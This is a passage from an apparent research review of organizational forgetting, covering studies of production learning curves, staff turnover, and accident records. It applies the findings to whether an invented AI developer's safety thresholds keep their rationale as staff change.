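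Benkard also tested an alternative explanation that fit the data almost as well as forgetting. He kept the classic learning curve and added a single marker for every plane built after the -500 came in, as though making two models at once was less efficient. He rejected this explanation because the timing was wrong. It missed the early part of the rise, and production of the -500 itself kept getting less efficient for about two years, while output was increasing and the range of models stayed the same. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on the shape of one curve from one aircraft programme.

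### Parts shortages and strikes

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that economists have overstated forgetting in manufacturing and that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they had seen what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes their method.

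Kleiner and his co-authors first compared costs before and after strikes, for both the MD-80 and the L-1011. During a strike, supervisors and managers take the assembly workers' places on the line and so stay familiar with the work. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The researchers took this as a sign that individual workers had got slightly out of practice while the organization had forgotten nothing.

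The strike comparison is good evidence against very fast forgetting, but it is a weak test of Benkard's rate. At that rate, a factory keeps 96% of its experience each month, so a complete three-month stoppage would destroy about 12%. On Benkard's estimate of the learning curve, this loss would raise the hours needed to build a plane by about 8%. That increase would also look slight, and it would fade as work resumed.

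Their second, stronger test used a model of MD-80 costs that included parts shortages, strikes, and aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft can raise production costs because an airline in a hurry may demand a replacement part from an unfinished plane, and workers then have to install another. The model closely matched actual costs without relying on forgetting, including during a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders.

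They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure. According to Clement, forgetting then played a much smaller role than in earlier work, though they still called it "important and interesting". They have shown that Benkard's estimate is probably too high, but their L-1011 result depends on how well the substitute measures parts shortages.

Shortages can look like forgetting. In another version of the invented boatyard, the yard forgets nothing. It has built 48 boats, the last eight during a slump, and its next boat should take 604 hours. Then orders recover, suppliers can't keep up, and workers waste about 200 hours on each boat installing parts out of sequence because the engines are late. An economist who knows only the output and the hours sees a boat that took about 800 hours. On the yard's learning curve, that corresponds to a stock of 20 boats, which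 is where a λ of about 0.82 a month would have left it. From this boat alone, the economist would wrongly conclude that the yard loses half its knowledge every three and a half months.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because both depend on a slump and a recovery. During a year of slow production, a factory can lose know-how and its suppliers can cut capacity. Both problems then appear in the same months, when orders return.

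Changes in products can also look like forgetting. Egelman and colleagues note that workers sometimes apply what they know about one product to another where it doesn't work, and that an analysis can mistake this for lost knowledge if it doesn't allow for it. Bongers found that each doubling of output cut the cost of two American fighter aircraft by about 14%, but that of the F-35A, which shares its production line with two other versions, by only about 9%. She suspects that mixed production explains the slower decline, and mentions that Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski found that costs rose when McDonnell Douglas built the DC-9 and the MD-80 together. This agrees with Benkard's finding that experience only partly carries over between models, even if one doubts his estimate of forgetting.

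Adding more variables may hide some real forgetting. A factory could run short of parts because the people who knew how to schedule deliveries for a busy line left during the slump. Attributing the extra hours to "parts shortages" would be correct about the immediate cause but would miss the lost knowledge behind it. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski have good grounds for thinking the published rates of forgetting are too high, but a model that fits the data without forgetting doesn't show that there was none.

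### Factories that seem to have forgotten nothing

Watkins, a procurement analyst for the US Army, looked for depreciation of know-how in the prices of three armoured vehicles, the M-113 personnel carrier and the M-60 and M-1 tanks. The rate of depreciation affects when the Army should hold competitions. If knowledge lasts, a company that has built a tank for years can build it more cheaply than any newcomer, so the Army should hold its competitions early. But a newcomer is at no disadvantage if knowledge fades within months, and the Army can then hold a competition whenever it likes.

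For the M-113 and the M-1, the best fit came with λ at exactly 1, which means no depreciation. For the M-60 it came with λ at 0, which means complete depreciation, but this result is weak evidence of forgetting. The price of an M-60 hardly fell as production went on, so there was no sign that the manufacturer had learned anything it could then forget. Watkins also used each model to predict price changes from one contract to the next. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.61 and 0.85 with the classic curve, and never above 0.35 with the forgetting model.

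The weakness of this study is that it uses prices. The Army negotiated most of them with a single supplier, so they reflect bargaining as well as labour. The M-1 figures in Watkins's appendix also fit the classic curve poorly. After inflation, the price of the M1A1 version rose from about $1.31 million in 1985 to $1.38 million in 1991, while the total number of M-1 tanks that the Army had bought nearly doubled. With his estimated slope, prices would have fallen by about 8%. Watkins treats each change of model as a separate jump in price, and these jumps explain most of the variation in his data, which leaves little from which to estimate forgetting.

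He adds an observation from Army plants that may be more useful than the price data. When his colleagues forecast labour hours, they assume that learning survives even a severe disruption and that the extra hours it causes gradually disappear. He says this approach has predicted when the effects would end to within one production lot, though much of the underlying data is proprietary.

Egelman and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence of no forgetting. Two of them, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple, also helped produce the original estimate for the Liberty ships, which gives the finding some extra weight. They studied an American-owned factory making high-technology hardware components in a developing country, using about ten years of weekly data. They also spent 19 days at the site, including two hours working on the production line. They estimated λ at 1.001 a week, with a standard error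 of 0.002, and concluded that the factory did not forget.

In a simple version of their analysis, the benefit of experience seemed to wear off as the factory produced more. This pattern disappeared once they accounted for the thousands of variations that individual customers had ordered. The factory had kept learning at the same rate while taking on more and more awkward orders. Ordinary production records would have led them to the wrong conclusion about learning, and may have led others to wrong conclusions about forgetting in the same way.

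Knowledge also transferred easily to new products there. In its first year, each new generation of the main product benefited at least as much, per unit, from experience with older generations as from its own, although the estimate is imprecise. This rate of transfer looks much higher than Lockheed's 70%. One reason may be that the factory's engineers deliberately focused on improving the newer generations.

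However, this estimate doesn't rule out forgetting, because small weekly losses compound. The usual margin of error around 1.001 extends down to about 0.997, and a λ of 0.997 a week would leave 86% of the know-how after a year, with a half-life of about four and a half years. Forgetting is also hardest to see when a factory is growing, as this one was throughout. It hired workers as demand rose and never had the long slump that gave Benkard his evidence.

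### Pizza franchises and car parts

Services might forget faster than factories, since many have high staff turnover and keep little of their knowledge in machinery. In the main study, *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple found that pizza franchise stores made pizzas more cheaply as they gained experience, but that this experience quickly lost its value.

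It is unclear how fast the stores lost their know-how. Benkard's range of 0.75 to 0.85 covers both this study and the Liberty ships. He treats it as a monthly rate and calculates that 5% to 15% of experience survives a year. But Darr and his co-authors used weekly records. If the rate is weekly, even 0.85 would remove half of a store's experience in a little over four weeks and almost all of it within a year. Either rate would be extreme, and anyone who quotes the range should check which period it refers to.

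Rapid forgetting is more plausible in a pizza store than in a shipyard, because almost all of a store's staff may be replaced within a year. But the store estimates could contain the same kind of error that Thompson found in the shipyard estimates. For example, a menu change that makes pizzas slower to prepare could be mistaken for forgetting.

Forgetting can also affect quality. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, and finds that forgetting affected the suppliers' gains from them. A supplier can lose quality without its workers slowing down, and a count of labour hours would miss that loss.

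### How the estimates compare

Apart from the original work on the Liberty ships, Egelman and colleagues list six studies that found significant depreciation and two that found little or none. This tally isn't much help, because it counts studies with and without good controls equally. The table gives the main estimates and the most serious doubt about each.

| Study | Setting | Persistence rate (λ) and period | Share left after a year | Main doubt |
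|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships, 13 yards | 0.75 a month | 3.2% | Poor data on new equipment and on the mix of ships |
| Thompson | Liberty ships, archival records | Much closer to 1; possibly 1 | Possibly all | A rate that may be zero could still be a small positive one |
| Darr, Argote and Epple | Pizza franchises | Between 0.75 and 0.85, as Benkard gives it | 3% to 14% if monthly; almost none if weekly | Unclear period; unusually high turnover |
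| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | 0.96 a month | 61% | No data on parts shortages |
| Kleiner and colleagues | MD-80 and L-1011 | No single rate; less forgetting than Benkard found | More than 61%, by implication | Substitute measure of shortages at Lockheed |
| Watkins | M-113 and M-1 armoured vehicles | 1 per production lot | All | Prices instead of labour hours |
| Egelman and colleagues | Hardware components | 1.001 a week | All; 86% at the edge of the margin of error | Steady growth, so little chance to see forgetting |

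The monthly rate of 0.75 should not be treated as typical of organizations, because it comes from one wartime programme and the later study of that programme did not reproduce it. The estimate for pizza franchises could be right for a business that replaces most of its staff every year, but it is a poor guide to organizations with lower turnover.

Benkard's rate is the best-supported estimate of substantial forgetting. It is more likely to be too fast than too slow, because the shortages he couldn't measure would have made Lockheed's forgetting look faster than it was. The results for two of the armoured vehicles and the hardware factory are consistent with no loss, though neither study could have ruled out a small one. A reasonable estimate, then, is that a business that keeps operating retains between half and all of its practical production skill after a year, which implies a half-life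 of at least about a year, with no upper limit.

Where a company falls within that range probably depends on what happens to its workforce. Benkard noted that the three industries where researchers had documented forgetting by then (ships, aircraft and franchises) all relied heavily on labour and on learning by individual workers, and had high staff turnover. The hardware factory also employed thousands of people, but it was expanding. Watkins suggests instead that experience loses its value where production methods change quickly and keeps it where they are stable. Nobody has tested either idea properly.

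All of these rates also describe knowledge that people use constantly, and nearly all the studies detect its loss only through higher costs or slower work. If a welder no longer knows why a joint goes in a certain place but still puts it there, the ship takes no more hours to build, so the loss doesn't show up in these measures.

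## Field studies and experiments on staff turnover

Benkard suspected that Lockheed forgot how to build planes cheaply because it kept losing the people who knew how, but he had no record of who had worked on which plane. Testing his idea would require knowing who did each job, how much practice that person had, and when they left. Few factories record all of this. Ambulance services come closer, because they record the crew on every run.

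### What leaves with a paramedic

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance runs to car crashes, falls, assaults and other injuries in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. They used records going back to 1991, covering about 613,000 runs, to calculate the paramedics' experience. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

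Ambulances suit this kind of study because dispatchers send whichever unit is near and free. In many workplaces, managers give the hardest jobs to their best people, which makes experienced staff look slower than they are. David and Brachet checked for this and found that a paramedic's experience was almost unrelated to the type of patient or accident.

The forgetting model from the production studies applies one persistence rate to all of a firm's past experience, no matter who acquired it. David and Brachet used separate rates for people who stayed and people who left. They estimated that a company keeps 77% of the value of a paramedic's experience after three months if he stays, but only 37% if he leaves. The table shows what these rates imply for a paramedic with 100 runs of experience, excluding any new runs.

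| | After three months | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paramedic stays | 77 | 59 | 35 |
| The paramedic leaves | 37 | 14 | 2 |

Even if the paramedic stays, the company loses 23 runs' worth of experience in the first three months, because his older practice no longer helps him as much. If he leaves, it loses another 40. After allowing for what a replacement contributes, David and Brachet attributed about 62% of the companies' forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skill. Without data identifying individual paramedics, they would have seen only the combined effect, a λ of 0.70 a quarter.

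The 62% figure depends partly on which other factors the model includes. In the simplest version, which doesn't adjust for differences between patients, turnover and fading skill had about the same effect on the companies. When David and Brachet adjusted for the procedures that crews performed and for patients' age, sex and race, the effect of turnover was about twice as large as that of fading skill, and it stayed near that level as they added further details. Turnover clearly matters here, but the exact ratio is less certain.

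Their data also help explain why the Liberty ship researchers, who had only hiring and separation rates, could miss the effect. When David and Brachet added such rates to their own model, the rates were not a useful measure of how much experience the companies had lost.

Comparing companies by their turnover rates can also overstate the harm from turnover. Across Mississippi, companies with more hiring and departures had much slower ambulances. Most of this difference disappeared when David and Brachet looked only at changes within the same area. They suggest that small companies tend to have high turnover rates and to serve rural places, where the drive to hospital is longer.

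An ambulance company probably loses more knowledge than most organizations when staff leave, because so much of the work depends on two people in a vehicle. Dispatchers can't match the best crew to the hardest case, and David and Brachet say this limits how far the company can make up for forgetting. Speed also tends to fade more than accuracy. A company that builds more of its knowledge into equipment and procedures should lose less when somebody resigns.

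The paramedics who stayed also got out of practice at specific tasks. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call made the next one take about a second longer. Answering other emergencies, such as strokes and heart attacks, seemed to help little. If reasons fade in a similar way, the biologist who argued for a threshold of two might stay at the developer but, after two years on other tests, struggle to explain why the threshold is there.

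### Losing ground by hiring

A company can also become less experienced on average without losing anybody. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, recorded who worked on the cutting line of a salted codfish processing company during each of 225 shifts in 2005 and 2006. The workers cut the fish with mechanical saws. The job requires little technical knowledge, but novices do it slowly because they are afraid of the blade.

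At first, about three permanent workers ran the line and produced more than 20% above the company's standard rate. When demand rose, the company added temporary workers and brought in permanent staff from elsewhere, and the crew grew to between six and ten. Output per hour of labour fell to about 20% below the standard. It rose above the standard again in the final period, when the crew numbered five or six and only one had a temporary contract. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed essentially the same throughout, so López and Suñé attribute the fall to inexperience.

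In the model fitted to these data, each doubling of the crew's average experience raises its efficiency by about 32%. So if four complete novices joined four veterans, the average would halve and efficiency would fall by about 24%.

Some of the loss may have had other causes. In the model, every permanent worker counts as fully experienced, though some had just come from other jobs in the company. The largest crews also worked only in the middle period, so crowding could explain part of the fall. López and Suñé argue against this because crews of three and of five or six both beat the standard, but those results don't show how well a crew of ten veterans would have done. The study also covers only one line in one company.

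The veterans still knew how to cut fish and the crew's total experience had gone up, so "dilution" is a better word for this than "forgetting", the term López and Suñé use. Dilution here means a fall in the share of staff who were present for some past event or decision, which hiring can cause even if nobody leaves.

Dilution works differently for skills and for reasons. Every fish cutter needs the skill, because an expert at one saw can't do the cutting for a novice at the next. But one person who remembers the reason for a rule can tell everyone else, as long as that person is present when the rule comes up. Suppose four people at the invented AI developer remember the pilot, and their department grows to forty. If the head of policy picks three of the forty at random to revise the threshold, there is a 72% chance that none of them remembers the pilot, even though all four people who do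 still work there and would have answered if asked.

### The second shift at a car plant

The codfish novices were slower because nothing on the line could replace practice with the saw. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) reports that newcomers at a car plant performed well almost immediately.

The plant had just redesigned its car, reorganized its assembly line and put its workers into teams, so it had a lot to learn. The data cover nearly 200,000 cars and several hundred operations on each. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, when production began in earnest. The average fell to about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the end of the year.

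Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second one with new workers, whose training was a week of watching the first shift. The new workers made slightly fewer mistakes than the first shift from the start, and their defect rate averaged 5% to 10% lower over the year. If the plant's knowledge had mostly been in the first shift's heads, the new workers should have repeated many of that shift's early mistakes.

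The pattern of defects suggests why. A fifth of the stations on the line accounted for more than 80% of the defects, and stations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other, even though different people worked there. Part of the problem therefore lay in the stations and could be fixed there. Once somebody has adjusted a tool or rearranged a workbench, the next person to use it benefits without knowing what was wrong before.

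Levitt and colleagues also used attendance records to see what happened when experienced workers were absent. Departments with more absences had more defects, but they estimated that keeping absences at the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%. When they let the persistence rate vary with attendance, it stayed between 0.964 and 0.984 a week. They concluded that much of what the plant had learned lay in its equipment and organization rather than in individual workers.

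Neither comparison fully tests turnover. An absent worker usually comes back, and in this plant the rest of the team rotated through the same tasks and could cover for him. The second shift joined a plant where the first shift was still working, and presumably so were the managers and engineers who had fixed the early problems. Defects on the first shift were roughly 15% higher during the three weeks when the second started up, possibly because the plant had moved people or attention to the newcomers. So new workers can take over a job quickly while the people who worked out how to do it are still there. We don't know how the second shift would have done if everyone on the first had quit when it started.

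The plant's knowledge also had limits unrelated to staff. Later in the year it began building two more versions of the car on the same line. By then, defects on the original had fallen by 85%, but the second version started with far more defects than the original and took four weeks to catch up. The third had not caught up by the end of the year, when it had about 16 defects per car, against about 8 for the other two. The third version's introduction coincided with a rise of nearly 30% in defects on the original, which it closely resembled.

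Putting knowledge into the workplace therefore protects it when people leave, but may help less when the product changes. A developer's virus test might survive the loss of the whole team that built it, then give poor results because its scoring script can't handle a new kind of model. Somebody would need to know what the script was for to repair it sensibly.

### Procedures that protect a store

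Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of data from stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The association depended on what they call process conformance, meaning how far managers try to make everyone do a task in the prescribed way. Rising turnover did considerable harm in stores where managers tolerated deviations from the procedures, but no measurable harm where managers enforced them.

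This makes sense if procedures preserve some of what employees know. A new employee in a store that enforces its procedures can follow the instructions for unpacking a delivery, while in a lax store the person who knew a quicker way may have left, and the newcomer has to ask around or improvise. However, managers who enforce procedures may also be better at hiring, training or planning shifts, and any of these could reduce the harm when somebody leaves.

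*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compared 30 divisions of one public agency and found an inverted U for tasks with many prescribed standards and rules. Performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then got worse beyond a certain point. Strict procedures may help an organization benefit from a few new people but fail to protect it when there are many. One possible reason is that somebody has to teach the procedures, which Levitt and March thought becomes harder when newcomers outnumber the people who know them.

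Researchers also disagree about the shape of the relationship between turnover and performance. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* counts more than 150 published studies and notes that researchers have found linear, U-shaped and inverted U-shaped relationships. It also analyzes two retail firms, separating the costs of turnover from the benefits. Turnover brought some benefit at one firm and none at the other, and the costs were larger at both.

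Nearly all of this evidence compares workplaces with higher and lower turnover. High turnover may cause poor performance, but poor performance may also cause high turnover, because people leave badly run workplaces. Ideally, a researcher would change turnover rates at random and measure the effect on performance.

*Middle managers, personnel turnover and performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2018) reports an experiment in which the chief executive of a large retail chain asked the managers of some stores to do what they could to keep staff from leaving. Turnover in those stores fell by a quarter for nine months, and a later reminder produced a similar but shorter fall. But a manager who spends more time persuading people to stay has less time for other work, so the experiment can't cleanly isolate the effect of keeping staff.

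### Which stores of knowledge last longest

These studies suggest a rough ranking of how well different kinds of company knowledge survive staff turnover. Experience that only one employee has is the most easily lost, as the ambulance companies found. Procedures survive better if managers enforce them and enough people remain to teach them, and knowledge built into tools seems to survive best.

Agrawal and Muthulingam's *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, the study of 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, provides the most direct comparison. It found that improvements built into a supplier's technology depreciated less than those put into its routines or taught to its workers. For example, if a drill makes a hole in the wrong place, the supplier can retrain the operator, change the order of the steps, or fit a guide that makes the mistake impossible. The guide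 keeps working after the operator leaves and after everyone stops following the instructions.

The way the knowledge was stored may not fully explain this finding. Suppliers choose which problems to solve with equipment, and a problem that a metal guide can solve may be simpler than one that needs retraining. Still, the finding agrees with what happened on the second shift at the car plant, where the researchers used a very different method.

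This ranking applies to practical know-how, and the order may be nearly reversed for the reasons behind a practice. The drill guide stays on the machine for years, but nobody can learn from it why it is there. In the invented safety provision, the most durable part is probably the number two in the scoring script, since it will determine which results pass until somebody replaces the software, whether or not anyone still knows the reason for it.

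A developer could help preserve the reason by storing it with the tool, for instance in a note beside the number in the script. None of these studies measured whether such notes last or whether people read them.

### Replacing members of small groups

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of the retail studies, because the experimenter decides who leaves. In *Group Learning Curves* (1995), Argote, Insko and colleagues had small groups make folded-paper objects over several work periods. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while in the others the researchers replaced one member after each period. All the groups improved with practice, but the stable groups improved more, and their lead grew with experience.

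The experiment also varied the difficulty of the task, and turnover did more damage when the task was simple. This may seem surprising, because a complicated job leaves more to explain to a newcomer. A possible reason is that groups with a complicated task kept finding new ways to do it, so some of what departing members knew was already out of date. Groups with a simple task settled on a good method early, so a newcomer mostly hurt their performance.

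This result doesn't show that turnover would do little harm to AI safety policies, even though they are also complicated. The paper-folders could check whether a new method was better by counting finished objects. Staff revising a safety threshold have no such count, so they may replace the old reasoning with something worse and not notice.

Rao and Argote (2006), in *Organizational Learning and Forgetting*, varied how much structure the groups had. Some had specialized roles and set procedures, and others worked things out as they went along. Replacing members harmed the structured groups less. This supports Ton and Huckman's result with a method that rules out better managers as the explanation, although a small laboratory group is very different from a chain of shops. Roles help because newcomers know what to do and everyone else knows what to expect from them.

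*Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* reports a similar result from a computer simulation. It compares how teams and hierarchies learn when they face a long series of related problems, each too complicated for one person to understand fully. The teams generally learned faster, but high turnover hurt the hierarchies less. The simulation assumes that each person decides from their own past experience, so it isn't evidence of how real managers behave, since they can also check a file or call a former colleague.

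The structure of a safety team could therefore matter as much as its turnover. If the invented developer assigns one post to check every test result against the purpose of the threshold, a new person in that post will at least know that the threshold has a purpose. Without such a post, the job falls to whoever takes an interest, and nobody may notice when that person leaves. The experiments support only part of this, because they tested whether structured groups worked better, and the newcomers weren't asked whether they understood the structure.

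### An arbitrary belief passed to newcomers

An older experiment tested the survival of an idea more directly. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell started a false tradition in small groups to see how long it would last. They relied on an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room usually seems to move, and people can be persuaded that it moves a long way. Confederates planted in the groups announced greatly exaggerated estimates of the movement, and the genuine participants mostly went along.

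Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the group members one at a time, first the confederates and then the earliest genuine participants. Each replacement began a new "generation". Each newcomer heard the others' estimates and later gave estimates that newer members heard. Eventually, nobody in the group had ever met a confederate.

*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, which reports a later experiment on the same problem, describes six versions of the earlier experiment. Two were baselines without confederates, in which one person judged alone or three people judged together. The other four varied the group size from two to four and the number of confederates from one to three. In all four, the estimates fell sharply towards the baseline as new people joined, but some of the exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate left, usually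 reported as four or five.

In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, a belief with no basis outlasted everyone who had a motive to spread it. It still died out before the experiment ended, even though each newcomer learned it directly from earlier members. The result partly supports both the view that arbitrary traditions last and the view that they fade. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't keep an arbitrary tradition going, because each new member shifts it slightly towards what they would have thought anyway.

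Weick and Gilfillan later ran a similar experiment with strategies for solving a task. Groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but quickly dropped a more complicated alternative. People seem to keep what works and is easy, and to abandon what is hard unless they can see the benefit.

A safety provision often takes hard work and brings no visible gain. The forty hours of outside testing in the invented provision cost money at every release, and if the filter is good, the testers find nothing. New staff who inherit this requirement without an explanation might gradually reduce it, much as Jacobs and Campbell's participants lowered their estimates. The provision would then drift towards whatever the new staff would have chosen without it. For the virus test, that might well be a comparison with the developer's previous model, because this is the obvious thing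 to measure and its danger is easy to miss.

A real provision would probably fade more slowly than the false belief did. Policies are written down, while the participants in the dark room had only each other's word. Each newcomer could also look at the light and find a reason to lower the estimate, but nobody can tell by looking at a threshold of two that it should be one and a half. Such a threshold might last a long time because nobody has grounds to change it, or it might change the first time somebody with authority has an incentive to change it.

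Laboratory generations also can't be converted directly into years. Each generation replaces only one person, so a group of four turns over about once in four or five generations. These replacements follow a schedule, while a company replaces people irregularly and a few employees stay for decades. The small group that decides on a safety policy could lose four or five members over several years, or in a single day through a reorganization.

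Jacobs and Campbell also did not test whether an explanation changes how long an estimate lasts, which is the comparison that matters most for safety policies. Their newcomers heard an estimate with no argument behind it, because there was none. If the first members could have explained why the light moved so far, later members might have kept the estimate for longer, or they might have spotted the flaw in the argument and dropped the estimate sooner.

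### Good performance by people who don't know why

The field studies follow real workers for months or years, but the workers usually choose when to leave, and the researcher has to guess what else changed at the same time. The experiments remove that doubt, but they put strangers together briefly on a task they will never do again. Both found that structure and set procedures reduced the harm from turnover, which is reassuring because their weaknesses differ. The evidence that equipment helps comes only from the field studies.

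The field studies and experiments provide little evidence about whether newcomers understand the job. David and Brachet timed ambulances, López and Suñé weighed fish, and Levitt and colleagues counted defects. Like the labour hours in the production studies, these measures would look the same whether or not the workers knew the reasons for what they did. Jacobs and Campbell did study a belief, but it was about how far a light moves, not about the reasons for a practice.

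A researcher could add such a measure with little effort. After the second shift had been running for a month, they could have picked twenty changes that the plant had made to its stations, asked workers on both shifts what each was for, and compared their answers with the engineers' notes. If the newcomers had known as much as the first shift, reasons would seem to spread along with good practice. If they had known almost nothing while making fewer defects, good practice could clearly spread without the reasons. Either result was possible, since newcomers who spent a week watching somebody work could also have asked questions.

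Procedures may even make the loss of reasons harder to notice. In Ton and Huckman's study, performance dropped when experienced people left the lax stores, which gave managers a sign that something was missing, but it held up in the strict stores. An AI developer with a well-documented virus test is like a strict store. A new team can run the test correctly from the first day, so managers won't be able to see from the results that the last person who knew why the threshold was two has left.

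## Accident and recall records: how safety lessons fade

Records of accidents and product recalls are a closer comparison for AI safety provisions than shipyard labour hours, because the reasons behind a provision are knowledge about a danger. People get much less practice with such knowledge than with a skill like welding, which shipyard workers use on every shift. If a coal mine's precautions against roof collapses work, no roof falls, and after some years few people there will have seen what the precautions prevent.

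Researchers use accident and recall records to study whether an organization behaves more safely after something goes wrong and whether the improvement lasts, but they still can't see what anyone remembers.

### Coal mines after a death

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asked whether American coal mines learn from disasters. His records covered 20,864 mines between 1983 and 2006 and included 938 fatal accidents. The table gives the main results from a summary by BYU, his university.

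| What happened | Fall in the risk of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| A minor accident at the same mine | 7% | One year |
| A fatal accident at another American mine | 2.5% to 3% | Stronger after three or four years, then tapering off |

Madsen expected mines to become safer after a death, but to his surprise they were just as dangerous as before within four or five years.

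He suggested that the memory is lost as miners leave, because annual turnover in the industry is 37%, but he couldn't test this with his data. The timing only partly fits this explanation. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40% of the workforce from the time of the accident would remain after two years, and 10% after five. The lesson should have weakened considerably in the first two years, but the protection began to fade only after that, perhaps because a few witnesses are enough to keep a whole crew careful.

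Managers could hardly have noticed the change from their own mine's record. Madsen put the average risk at one fatal accident per mine every 250 years, or 0.4% a year, and an 85% cut would lower that to 0.06%. At either rate, a mine goes nearly every year without a death.

Because fatal accidents are so rare, the 85% estimate is also less certain than it sounds. At average risk, 938 fatal accidents would be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, even if nobody had learned anything. Mines that have had one death are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the true number is likely higher, but the estimate still depends on few events.

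### What rocket launches teach

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the organizations kept 89% of their knowledge from failures after a year, but only 34% from successes. If those rates stayed constant, they would lose half their knowledge from failures in about six years and half their knowledge from successes in less than eight months.

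One likely reason is that failures lead to investigations. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA hardly looked into the foam loss. The following year the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Later employees therefore had a thorough record of the Columbia accident to consult, but not of the Atlantis foam loss, even though it was a warning about the same danger.

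If the investigation is what preserves the lesson, an organization can learn it without a disaster. Desai advises organizations to analyse small failures and near misses (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). An AI developer could similarly write up an imagined attack as thoroughly as a real one, although nobody would be demanding answers.

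Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, so the 34% figure, which is a share of that learning, is shaky.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a broader doubt about how researchers in this field test for learning. They usually test whether the chance of failure at each attempt depends on the number of earlier successes and failures. The article applies this method to randomly generated records of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. These records involve no learning, but the method still indicates that past failures make new ones less likely.

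The error comes from the way the counts build up. Suppose we group the attempts by the number of earlier failures. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because that failure moves the next attempt into a new group. Failures therefore seem to become more likely as successes accumulate. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, the method offsets this apparent rise by estimating that past failures make later attempts safer.

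The article then examines liver transplants in the United States. By the usual method, transplant centres appear to have learned from patients who died within a day of surgery. A simpler test, based only on the previous operation, shows no such benefit. After such a death, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die.

The article lists Madsen and Desai's study among work that uses similar methods. It doesn't claim to refute these studies, since each adds controls that may reduce the problem. But random records produce the same pattern Madsen and Desai reported, in which organizations learn from failure and not from success. The coal mine study is not on the list, and its result is harder to explain as a product of random records, because a running count of past accidents never falls, yet the protection in the mines disappeared within five years. It is plausible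 that lessons from serious failures last longer, since the effect of minor accidents in the mines also faded sooner than the effect of deaths. The 89% figure is too doubtful to apply to other organizations.

### Airlines and lasting improvements

Some safety improvements do last. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for large U.S. airlines over three decades. American Airlines' rate fell from about 25 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s to about 4 in the early 1980s. The other airlines with figures for both periods also improved, though not always steadily.

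Much of this probably came from better aircraft and stricter rules, which don't depend on anyone remembering a particular crash. A death at one mine made other mines safer for more than two years, and the effect grew in the third and fourth years, probably because regulators had tightened the rules there too by then. Outside rules can keep a precaution in place after people have stopped thinking about the accident that led to it.

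In their own analysis, which covers 1983 to 1997, Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more when their earlier accidents had varied causes, though this applied mainly to specialist airlines. An executive told them about two accidents at one airline within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics forgot to replace the engine drive covers, and the plane lost oil in flight. The airline looked for a connection and found that its emphasis on punctual departures had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

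The study can't show how long that lesson lasted, and its method is also among the doubtful ones listed. But the example shows how much the content of a lesson matters. If the airline had kept only a rule about de-icing, it would have had no protection against the next hurried mechanic. A developer that keeps a threshold without its rationale has the same weakness.

### Drug companies and changing priorities

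In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that organizations repeatedly learn about safety and then forget. They developed this theory from NASA's loss of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on pharmaceutical companies. In their view, a serious error shifts a company's focus towards safety and away from other goals, such as innovation. As this effect weakens, the company returns to those other goals, which leads to new errors.

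UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes the test. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Such errors could lead to a drug's withdrawal for safety reasons, a refusal by the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and by scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, patent applications fell while testing and articles rose, but the extra caution later declined. UT Austin doesn't say how many years this decline took, so the evidence from coal mines remains a better guide to how quickly caution fades.

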